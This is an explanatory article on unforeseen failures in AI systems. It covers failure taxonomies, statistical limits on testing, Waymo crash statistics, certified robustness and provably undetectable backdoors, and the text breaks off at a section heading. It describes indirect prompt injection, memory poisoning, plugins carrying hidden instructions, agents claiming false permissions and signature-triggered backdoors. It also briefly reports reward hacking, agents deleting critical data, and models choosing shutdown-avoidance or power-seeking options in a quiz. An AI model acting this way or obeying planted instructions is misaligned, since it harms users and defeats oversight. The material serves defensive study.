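# Unforeseen technical failures in AI systems: breakdown, loss of robustness, model theft and denial of service

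## What an unforeseen technical failure is

An unforeseen technical failure in an AI system is a malfunction that the people who built or run the system did not expect. Some happen without an attacker, as when a chat service goes down after a software update or a medical classifier loses accuracy after a hospital buys a new scanner. Attackers cause others deliberately by sending inputs that make the system give wrong answers, copying the model, or overloading the service until legitimate users cannot reach it. Engineers use the term "failure mode" for each distinct way a system can fail, whether it has happened thousands of times or not at all. The practical problem is how much people can learn about a failure mode before it does serious damage.

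### The parts of an AI service

Many current services start from a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains once and many applications share. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual sequence. The developer trains the model on a very large body of data, much of it from the internet, then adjusts it using example answers that people wrote and people's ratings of its outputs. The result is a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it. Serving software loads the weights onto specialised chips and queues the requests that users and other programs send through an interface. The company that builds the application often adds standing instructions, documents that the software looks up when a question arrives,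 and tools such as a web browser. A system in which the model's output selects and operates such tools over many steps is called an agent.

Every one of these parts can fail. Training data may contain errors, or material that an attacker planted there (poisoning). Even good data can stop matching the world. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Robustness is how far a system keeps working correctly when inputs or conditions differ from those its makers planned for. Thieves can copy the weights, a flood of requests can overwhelm the interface, and the serving software has bugs. A chip can return a wrong number. If a fault produces plausible output and no error message, engineers call it a silent failure, and it may go on for a long time before anyone notices. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model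 applications to a design in which instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. This lets an attacker hide an instruction in a web page that the model will process, which is called indirect prompt injection.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes how an agent's hallucination (an invented statement) can lead to a wrong tool call and then distort later steps. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) cites industry reports of agents that deleted critical data, failed to end processes or made up parameters for other programs' interfaces. Failures can also come from outside the model. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) distinguishes failure of the agent itself from malfunction of the tools and resources it relies on, though the two can look the same to a user.

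If many applications run on one foundation model, a flaw in that model can affect all of them. A single fault that disables several systems thought to be independent is called a common-cause failure. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the models developers use as safeguards, to detect harmful interactions, may fail together with the models they monitor.

### Three senses of "unforeseen"

The word "unforeseen" covers at least three situations, and they call for different evidence.

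An unknown class is a kind of failure that nobody has described. In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), a list of the ways agents can fail. Fourteen months later, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added a category with no counterpart in the first list, visual attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen. For instance, an attacker can manipulate such an agent with text too small for a person to read.

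A class of failure can still surprise one group of engineers, though, after another group has published a description of it. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe how computer-vision researchers were surprised in 2014 by adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong. Spam-filtering researchers had published the same phenomenon for simpler models in 2004.

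An unknown instance is an undiscovered case of a familiar kind of failure. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, appeared in January 2026. A security audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities, according to Microsoft, including one that let an attacker run code on a victim's machine after a single click. Remote code execution is among the oldest categories in software security, so finding this case required only a close look at the program.

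In the remaining sense of "unforeseen", people know a failure can happen but not how often. Bryan and colleagues had already listed memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions in an agent's stored memory for the agent to retrieve later. After a year of tests on deployed systems, Microsoft reported that its testers had seen memory poisoning "at high frequency", but gave no percentage. That is not enough to estimate next year's losses, and how often professional testers succeed does not measure how often real attacks happen.

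### Confidentiality, integrity, availability and breakdown

Security specialists sort failures by the property that the system loses. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a joint work from Microsoft and Harvard, adapt the three standard properties to machine learning:

- Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can get at the data, the algorithm and the model.
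- Integrity means that only authorised parties can modify the system.
- Availability means that authorised parties can reach it.

Model theft is a loss of confidentiality. A thief may take the file of weights, or may reconstruct all or part of the model from its answers to queries, which is called model extraction. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is an ordinary engineering method, but it is a form of copying if the original model's owner has not permitted it.

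Denial of service makes a system unavailable, too slow or too expensive for its legitimate users. Attackers can cause it by sending huge numbers of requests or through an energy-latency attack, which uses inputs that make the model do far more computation than usual.

Wrong outputs are harder to classify as integrity violations, because someone who submits an adversarial example only sends a query, as any customer might, and changes nothing in the system. Siva Kumar and colleagues still classify such attacks this way. The NIST definition works better here, because Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as forcing a system to perform against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants.

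The meaning of "availability" has also shifted. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, count an attack as an availability violation if it causes so many errors that normal operation suffers, even if the system stays up and answers promptly. An attack that makes a spam filter block legitimate mail would qualify. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify indiscriminate poisoning, which has this effect, under integrity, though they note that it resembles denial of service. Figures for "availability attacks" from different authors may therefore cover different kinds of attack. In the narrower usage, denial of service means that the answer comes late, at ruinous cost or not at all, and wrong answers delivered on time are treated as a separate problem.

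Breakdown is a failure that no attacker caused, whether in the model, the surrounding software or the hardware. It can make a system lose any of the three properties. A bug may show one customer another customer's data, a faulty chip may corrupt an answer, and a botched update may take the service offline. Much of what outsiders know about such events comes from postmortems, which are operators' published accounts of what caused a failure and how they found and fixed it.

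### The main classifications

Siva Kumar and colleagues list 11 intentional failures, which involve an attacker, and six unintentional ones, which do not, so that engineers, lawyers and policymakers can use the same terms. For each intentional failure, they record which property it compromises, how much the attacker must know, and whether the attacker breaches any access control in the traditional sense. In seven of the 11, including adversarial examples, poisoning and model extraction, the attacker breaches no access control and uses the service much as a customer would. In the other four, a dishonest provider recovers a customer's training data, an attacker tampers with a model that others download, a training contractor inserts a hidden backdoor, or an attacker exploits ordinary bugs in the underlying software.

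Two of the six unintentional failures concern systems that learn by trial and error. One is reward hacking, in which the system earns its reward in a way the designer did not intend, and the other is destructive side effects. The other four failures are distribution shift, errors on unaltered inputs, common corruptions such as noise or tilting in an image, and testing under unrealistic conditions. The last category draws on the argument that defenders think about attackers who subtly alter a stop sign but overlook the sign that the wind has knocked down.

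The 2019 list barely mentions denial of service, and no entry has it as its main purpose. Outages and hardware faults are absent. The definition of an unintentional failure largely excludes them because it requires the system to produce "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome", whereas a crashed server produces no outcome and a miscalculating chip produces an incorrect one.

The NIST taxonomy is narrower and more detailed. Vassilev and colleagues treat predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast) separately from generative AI, and sort the attacks on each by four features: the stage of the attack and the attacker's goal, capabilities and access, and knowledge. The goals are to break the system's availability, integrity or privacy, which includes the secrecy of its weights. Generative AI adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on the system's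 outputs. Access ranges from controlling part of the training data, to controlling documents that the model will process, to only being able to send queries. Knowledge of the system ranges from full, in "white-box" attacks, to little or none, in "black-box" attacks. White-box attacks include adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs to beat a defence they know about.

An energy-latency attack, for example, targets availability, takes place after deployment, and needs only query access and no inside knowledge. Some techniques fall into several categories, such as indirect prompt injection, which is listed under availability, integrity and privacy.

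Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy excludes flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as plain inaccuracy. It also leaves out conventional attacks on the computing platform, which older cybersecurity taxonomies cover. It therefore includes extracting a model through queries but not breaking in and copying the file of weights, even though the copied file gives the thief the whole model.

Bryan and colleagues list 27 failure modes for AI agents. Ten are new with agents, such as one agent impersonating another. The other 17, such as hallucination or the exhaustion of resources, already existed in other AI systems but matter more in agents. The list is also divided into 16 security failures and 11 safety failures. Microsoft defines security failures as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures as failures of responsible use that often harm users or society.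 Denial of service is in a separate list of eight effects, which is sensible because several failure modes can cause it.

The material came from Microsoft's own tests, from reviews by its internal teams and from interviews with outside developers. Bryan and colleagues leave out failures that agents inherit from the underlying model unless the agent setting adds something to them, and they say the list is incomplete. The 2026 update added seven entries. None is a breakdown, and they include plugins that carry hidden instructions and agents that claim false permissions from other agents.

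| Failure | Siva Kumar and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues | Bryan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy falls when conditions change | Yes | No | No |
| Altered or planted input causes wrong output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copying a model through queries | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copying the weights through a break-in | Partly, as exploited software bugs | No | No |
| Inputs that use up computation | No | Yes | Yes |
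| Outage from a software bug, or a faulty chip | No | No | No |

The bottom row is probably empty because all three lists came largely from security specialists, who start by assuming there is an attacker.

### Known and unknown unknowns

Biggio and Roli raise a more basic doubt about such lists. They argue that machine learning was developed on closed-world problems, in which the designer knows every possible state of the world but not which one will occur. They call these known unknowns, a term taken from a speech by Donald Rumsfeld, a former US defence secretary. (The car-safety standard ISO 21448 makes a related division into known and unknown scenarios.) A deployed system works in an open world, where it can receive an input unlike anything in its training data and misclassify it with high confidence. Anyone who models attacks in advance has to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge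 and capabilities, and can specify only what they have thought of. Attack modelling therefore covers known unknowns, but in many security problems the real threat comes from unknown unknowns.

Biggio and Roli give the example of the zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw that the defender does not yet know about. Many of these flaws are unknown instances of a known type, so a defender with a list of types would still know where to look. The history of spam, which they also recount, is a better example. Early filters analysed text, and spammers evaded them by misspelling suspicious words or adding innocent ones. In 2005 spammers began to put the whole message into an attached image. A designer who had modelled every possible misspelling would still have missed this, having assumed that the message was text.

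The reply comes partly from the same researchers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Roli, accept that a model of the attacker misses whatever is unknown or changing about the attacker, but they claim that it delays new attacks. If a designer simulates the likely attacks and fixes the weaknesses before release, opponents should need more time, skill and money to find a new weakness. This claim rests on reasoning rather than measurement, and the spam case does not settle it. Image spam declined after designers improved their filters, but the researchers call the cause debatable because image spam also cost more to make and send. Biggio and Roli grant that modelling attacks in advance mitigates unknown unknowns, so the two positions differ mostly in their emphasis on how much danger remains afterwards.

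A taxonomy can also show where nobody has looked. Biggio, Corona and colleagues classify attacks in a grid, by the stage of the attack and the property it violates. One cell holds availability attacks on a model already in use, which they wrote in 2014 were "not currently considered to be of interest". The NIST taxonomy of 2025 lists energy-latency attacks in that position. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sorts work on agent security along six dimensions, including the phase of the system's life and the type of evidence, to expose gaps in the research. An empty cell narrows the search considerably, but someone still has to investigate it. A grid also cannot show gaps along a dimension it leaves out. For example, hidden instructions in plugin descriptions had no cell before agents began to process those descriptions.

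How much this matters depends on how many failures are new in kind rather than new cases of old kinds. Two figures from 2026 give a rough idea, though they are not strictly comparable. One audit of one product found 512 vulnerabilities, while a year of tests on many deployed agents led Microsoft to add seven categories. If that proportion is close to typical, an incomplete list of classes still covers most of what goes wrong. The case for a list is simpler for breakdown, because no opponent is looking for another way in, and a repaired bug stays repaired until someone changes the software around it.

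Biggio and Roli propose detecting unfamiliar inputs as they arrive and, where necessary, asking a person. This approach is attractive because it needs no list of attacks. One version rejects any input that lies too far from the training data. The designer must set the limit, and a tighter limit stops more attacks but also rejects more legitimate inputs. The method fails against an adversarial example whose internal features match those of ordinary inputs from another class, because the detector does not register it as unfamiliar. It also does not help with faults outside the model, such as a server that has run out of memory.

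## What mathematics can say about failures not yet seen

Mathematics can set limits on failures that have never happened. A long run of tests without a failure limits how common failures can be. The failures already logged give some indication of how many of the next ones will be of a new type. For some models, researchers can prove that no small change to an input will alter the output. Most of these results assume that future inputs will resemble past ones, so their practical value depends heavily on how far that is true.

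### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each trial with the same unknown probability p, and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no influence on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely, so a tester who sees one can rule out large values of p. By convention, testers rule out any value that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left standing solves

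(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000.

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. The 95% means that, whatever the true rate, a tester who follows this procedure will set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. The tester also has to recognise failures. If the checks catch only half of them, a clean run of n trials supports a bound of only 6/n, which is a real problem when failures are silent.

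The developer of a chat service can easily run a million test queries and, if none fails, conclude that the failure rate is below about 3 per million. But if the service then handles a billion queries a day, that bound still allows about 3,000 failures a day.

### How many miles show that a driverless car is safe

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each mile is a trial and each death is a failure, dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour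 would need about 12.5 years.

This is the best case, because a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to estimate the rate, rather than only set an upper limit on it. An estimate within 20% of the true value requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing that they were safer at all would take roughly 5 billion miles. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more frequent. Police-reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so even a few million miles without one are informative.

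RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many of the cars were already on the road. That is roughly what happened. By the end of June 2026, the cars of Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, according to Waymo's own analysis. The company reports 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury than people driving in the same areas, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. That is about three of these serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small count, but even its 95% upper bound, about 7.8, is far below 58.

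Waymo's 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million only by coincidence, and they don't pass the test, because the 275 million must be miles without a death. Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries, and it acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatalities. Even if nobody had died, 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. The human rate is also the wrong comparison for Waymo, since it includes freeways, motorcycles and lorries across the whole country, whereas Waymo's analysis covers ordinary streets in five urban areas with hardly any snow. The analysis leaves out freeways, from which California barred the company's driverless cars in November 2026 after several drove into a construction closure.

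Kalra and Paddock also assumed a single fleet with a fixed failure rate, whereas Waymo pools every software release since it began driving without a human. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, objects in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the cars that drove many of those miles may differ from the cars on the road today. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool versions, and even manufacturers, when studying technologies such as automatic braking. Recent miles also dominate the total because the fleet has grown so fast. Both points are fair, but they support claims about the programme as a whole much better than claims about next month's software.

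The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. US regulators estimate that about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises its human injury rate to allow for them. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%, which is still large. A separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, differs more from Waymo's figure. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the institute's results by city, which look odd beside Waymo's.

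| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis | Crash rate, IIHS study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower |

Both analyses favour Waymo in all three cities, but San Francisco is its best city in one and its worst in the other. The two analyses count different kinds of crash. Waymo also adjusts its benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and human drivers have more crashes in dense districts. Either difference could explain San Francisco's change in rank, and more mileage would not show which one does.

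For deaths, Waymo has tried a different kind of evidence. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This method avoids the problem of having too few miles, but it can only test crashes that people have already had, so it cannot find those that only a driverless car would cause.

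### Rates too low for any test

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants work to much stricter targets than one death per 100 million miles. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion (10⁻⁹) chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy should expect to wait about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the expected wait is still 114 years.

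Engineers can also fix bugs as they find them, and a statistician can fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extend it. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier NASA-era experiment. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to about 0.0008 over six stages of repair. The fitted curve suggested that the program would meet the target once engineers had removed 23 bugs. But each remaining bug was rarer than the last. The 23rd would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so at ten inputs a second it would take 340,000 years to find. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

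The exception is a system that receives only one input a day in use. If engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test for the same target shrinks to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight computers receive ten or more inputs a second. It is more relevant to AI, since a model that gives a few important answers a day can answer millions of test questions. But somebody still has to know the right answers, and Butler and Finelli note that checking an output often takes much longer than producing it.

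Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit by considering how much confidence a failure-free record can justify. If every failure rate is treated as equally plausible at the start, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving a further s hours is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 1% chance of lasting another 100,000. To reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for the next ten hours, it would need 10¹⁰ failure-free hours, the same figure as before. They concluded that it is often impossible to demonstrate that a system meets the most critical requirements, even if it does.

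Engineers have tried to get round this by combining several weaker systems. Suppose that three separately written programs each fail on one input in 10,000, and that the majority decides. If the failures are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in 100 million. If each program instead shares 1% of its failures with each of the others, the rate rises to about three in a million, a hundred times as high. Butler and Finelli point out that nobody can confirm independence by experiment at these rates, because joint failures are too rare to observe. The same difficulty applies when a developer uses one language model to supervise another and multiplies their error rates.

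Testers need less testing to reach a given level of confidence if they start with the belief that the failure rate is low. Good engineering practice, or a proof that part of the code is correct, can justify that belief. The final confidence then depends on this earlier judgement, and such judgements have a mixed record. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are relatively modest. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, was still asking what regulators should do, given how often expensive analyses that declare accidents sufficiently improbable turn out to be wrong.

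### Estimating how many failures will be of a new type

The rule of three applies only when no failures have been recorded, and most AI services have recorded some. Their failure logs can instead be used to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new type. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures seen. The British statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

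If a company has logged 200 failures and sorted them by type, and 30 types have occurred exactly once, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 30/200, or 15%. The last failure in the log was of a new type only if its type appears nowhere else, which is true of 30 of the 200 failures. If failures arrive in random order, each of the 200 was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one was of a new type is 15%. The next failure should have about the same chance.

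The algebra confirms this. A type that makes up a share q of all failures appears exactly once among N failures with probability N × q × (1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹. Summing this over all types and dividing by N gives the sum of q × (1 − q)ᴺ⁻¹, which is exactly the chance that failure number N is of a type missing from the first N − 1. This equality holds regardless of how many types exist or how common each one is.

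The margin of error is fairly wide. If 15 types had occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation would put the true figure between about 8% and 22%. If the 200 failures came from a million queries, the estimate implies that failures of unseen types occur at about 30 per million. A company that permanently fixed every type in its log would therefore still expect about 30 failures per million queries, down from 200.

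The estimate does not measure how serious the unseen failures are. The missing 15% could be one fairly common type or a thousand rare ones, and one of those could be disastrous. The estimate also depends on how finely the log is sorted. If each of the 512 vulnerabilities in the OpenClaw audit is its own type, then every type has occurred once and the estimated chance that the next vulnerability will be new is 100%. If they are sorted under broad headings such as remote code execution, very few headings will contain a single case and the estimate will be close to zero. Fine sorting estimates the share of unknown instances and broad sorting the share of unknown classes, so a published figure means little without the list of types used.

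Good-Turing estimation also assumes that the observed failures are roughly a random sample. Users' reports may come close to this, but security testers' findings don't, because testers tend to look hardest where they have just found a failure.

### Forecasting rare outputs from small tests

Testers can learn something about a language model even from tests it passed. These models choose their words partly at random, so the same query may lead to a refusal thousands of times and to a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a specified unwanted behaviour. Because the model computes a probability for each possible next word, a tester can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer without seeing the model give it. Each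 passed test then yields its own small probability, where an ordinary test would record only a zero.

The largest elicitation probabilities matter most, since a large deployment will include queries riskier than any in the test. Hydrologists use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such maxima, to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that among the riskiest queries the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

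A made-up example shows how fast the risk can grow. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest 0.1% of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent falls from 6 to 4, two-thirds of its previous size. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds again, giving 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 10,000 queries should then succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60.

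Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological subjects. They had a separate model write 100,000 queries for each subject. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 would be, for two versions of Claude and the base models behind them. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, did worse.

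The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, so a large ratio often meant a small difference in actual risk, and the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are the dangerous errors here because a developer who thinks the risk is low is more likely to release the model.

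The same measurements can show the combined risk from many queries that each look harmless. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is 63%. Jones and colleagues found in their data that the total risk could be high even when no single query reliably produced a bad output for an attacker.

They also sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of relying on the probability of one fixed sentence. The forecasts then correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, the model answered multiple-choice questions under many different standing instructions, and the unwanted behaviour was choosing an option such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error for the worst case was 0.05, against 0.12 for the bell curve. They acknowledge that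 a model's choice in a quiz may not match what it does as an agent.

The largest gap is between these experiments and real use. No forecast reached more than three orders of magnitude beyond its test, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones requires six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold that far but could not check it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecasts the worst case among unseen queries, using estimates of each query's risk that require less computation, but it extrapolates much less far. It takes 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, puts 30% of these 7,725 in the test and treats the other 70% as the deployment. The deployment is therefore little more than twice the size of the test, and both come from the same pool of questions.

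### Certificates for small changes to an input

Failure rates are of limited use against someone who alters inputs on purpose, because that person can look for a rare failure and repeat it. Attackers have broken many defences that engineers had only tested, which gave researchers a reason to look for proofs of robustness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a proof that works for classifiers of any size.

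The method takes an image, adds random noise to every pixel value, asks the classifier for an answer, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The final answer is the class that wins most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma). Let pA be a lower bound on the winning class's share of the answers, and pB an upper bound on the runner-up's share. Cohen and colleagues proved that the final answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

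R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value.

The proof works by finding the worst possible classifier. Moving the image a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations. At worst, this reduces the winner's share from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and raises the runner-up's share from pB to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). The two shares become equal when d reaches R. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works inside, so it applies to large neural networks.

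A radius of 1.16 is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of 1.73, so the certificate does not cover it. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels alters each value by about 0.003, less than one step on the usual 256-level scale. Adding more noise gives a larger radius but makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer at a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images.

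The certificate also depends on sampling, because nobody knows pA exactly. If all of 100,000 noisy copies produce the same answer, the reasoning behind the rule of three implies that pA is at least 0.99993, with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, that limits the certified radius to about 1.9, however good the classifier is. Certifying a single answer this way takes 100,000 runs of the model.

The theorem proves that the answer will not change, but not that it is correct. It does not cover rotated images, fog or a new model of scanner, since these usually change an image by far more than R. Text needs a different measure of distance, because replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. The proof concerns a mathematical function, so it does not cover bugs in the serving software, faulty chips, stolen weights or floods of requests.

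### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in some cases, a company that has somebody else train its model has no practical way to find a backdoor by inspecting or testing the model. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever planted it change the model's output at will, here by slightly altering any input.

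The first theorem applies to any classifier that the buyer can only send queries to. The dishonest trainer adds a component that checks whether certain fine details of an input form a valid digital signature, the kind of code that proves who sent a message. If they do, the component flips the output; otherwise the model behaves exactly like an honestly trained one. Only the holder of a secret key can produce valid signatures, so anyone else who found even one input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature. The theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security does. Seeing some inputs altered to carry a signature would not help a third party make new ones.

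A buyer who can inspect the weights might spot the component that checks signatures. The second theorem rules out this kind of detection for a narrower family of models, which consist of a simple classifier trained on top of a layer of random numbers. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a secretly skewed distribution. Telling the skewed numbers from honest ones would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. If they are right, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with full access to the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple neural network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

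The proof of the second result does not cover the large networks behind current language models, and neither theorem measures how often anyone plants a backdoor. The theorems rule out a general method for certifying any model as clean by examining it. It also follows that a trainer can produce a model that no efficient test can tell from a robust one, even though every input has an adversarial example. The same work offers a partial remedy that does not require detection. Averaging a model's answers over random changes to the input, much as randomized smoothing does, can neutralise triggers smaller than the noise, provided that the correct answers vary smoothly from one input to the next.

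### When future inputs differ from past ones

The rule of three, Good-Turing and the extreme-value forecasts all depend on the tests being a fair sample of future inputs. Suppose a system passes a million tests without failure, but 0.1% of the inputs in use are of a kind that the tests never included. Because the system might fail on all of these, the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3 per million to about 1,003 per million. Nearly all of that comes from the untested 0.1%, so more tests of the old kind would barely reduce it.

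If the tests included every kind of input, but in the wrong proportions, they can still bound the failure rate in use. When no input is more than ten times as common in use as it was in testing, the failure rate is at most ten times the bound from the tests. This is a good reason to test unusual conditions deliberately, but it helps only with conditions that somebody has thought of. Waymo's mileage has the same limitation. According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Even a perfect record on those roads would therefore not bound the failure rate elsewhere.

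A software change causes a similar problem even when the inputs stay the same. Strictly, each new version starts with no trials. If a new release of a driving system covers 10 million miles without a death, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 28 times the human rate. Injury crashes are more common. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles, people would have had about 38 over that distance, so it would soon be clear if a release was no better than human drivers. A developer that updates often can therefore still have good statistics on minor harm, but its statistics on deaths will always be out of date. Waymo relies instead on a set of tests and a written safety argument for each release, and uses the mileage afterwards to check that this process works.

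Engineers can apply evidence from an old version of a system to a new one if they can show that the change did not affect the behaviour in question. With conventional software, they can sometimes show this by tracing which parts of the program the change affects. Retraining a neural network can alter all of its weights, leaving no unchanged part to rely on.

The assumption fails most badly against an attacker, who chooses the inputs. A failure rate of one in a million is excellent if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker who tries a million random inputs will probably find a failure and can then use it every time. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are the extreme case, since a buyer could run any feasible number of ordinary tests, see no difference from a model without a backdoor, and correctly calculate a tiny failure rate for ordinary use. Jones and colleagues limited their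 experiments to attackers who do not adapt to the model, and they leave open how well the forecasts hold when the queries change. They suggest measuring elicitation probabilities continuously on live traffic, so that a developer can refit the line as users' behaviour changes. This would help with gradual drift but do little against an attacker whose first query of a new kind already works.

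## Experiments on breakdown without an attacker

Good test results are weak evidence of how a system will perform under conditions that the tests left out. Researchers can learn more by changing the conditions on purpose and measuring how far performance falls. In experiments without an attacker, they blur a photograph, have a user explain a task over several messages, or leave an agent to run a business for a simulated year. Nearly all these experiments test the model by itself. Faulty chips and bugs in serving software also cause breakdowns, but most evidence on those comes from operators' records.

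### Damaged photographs

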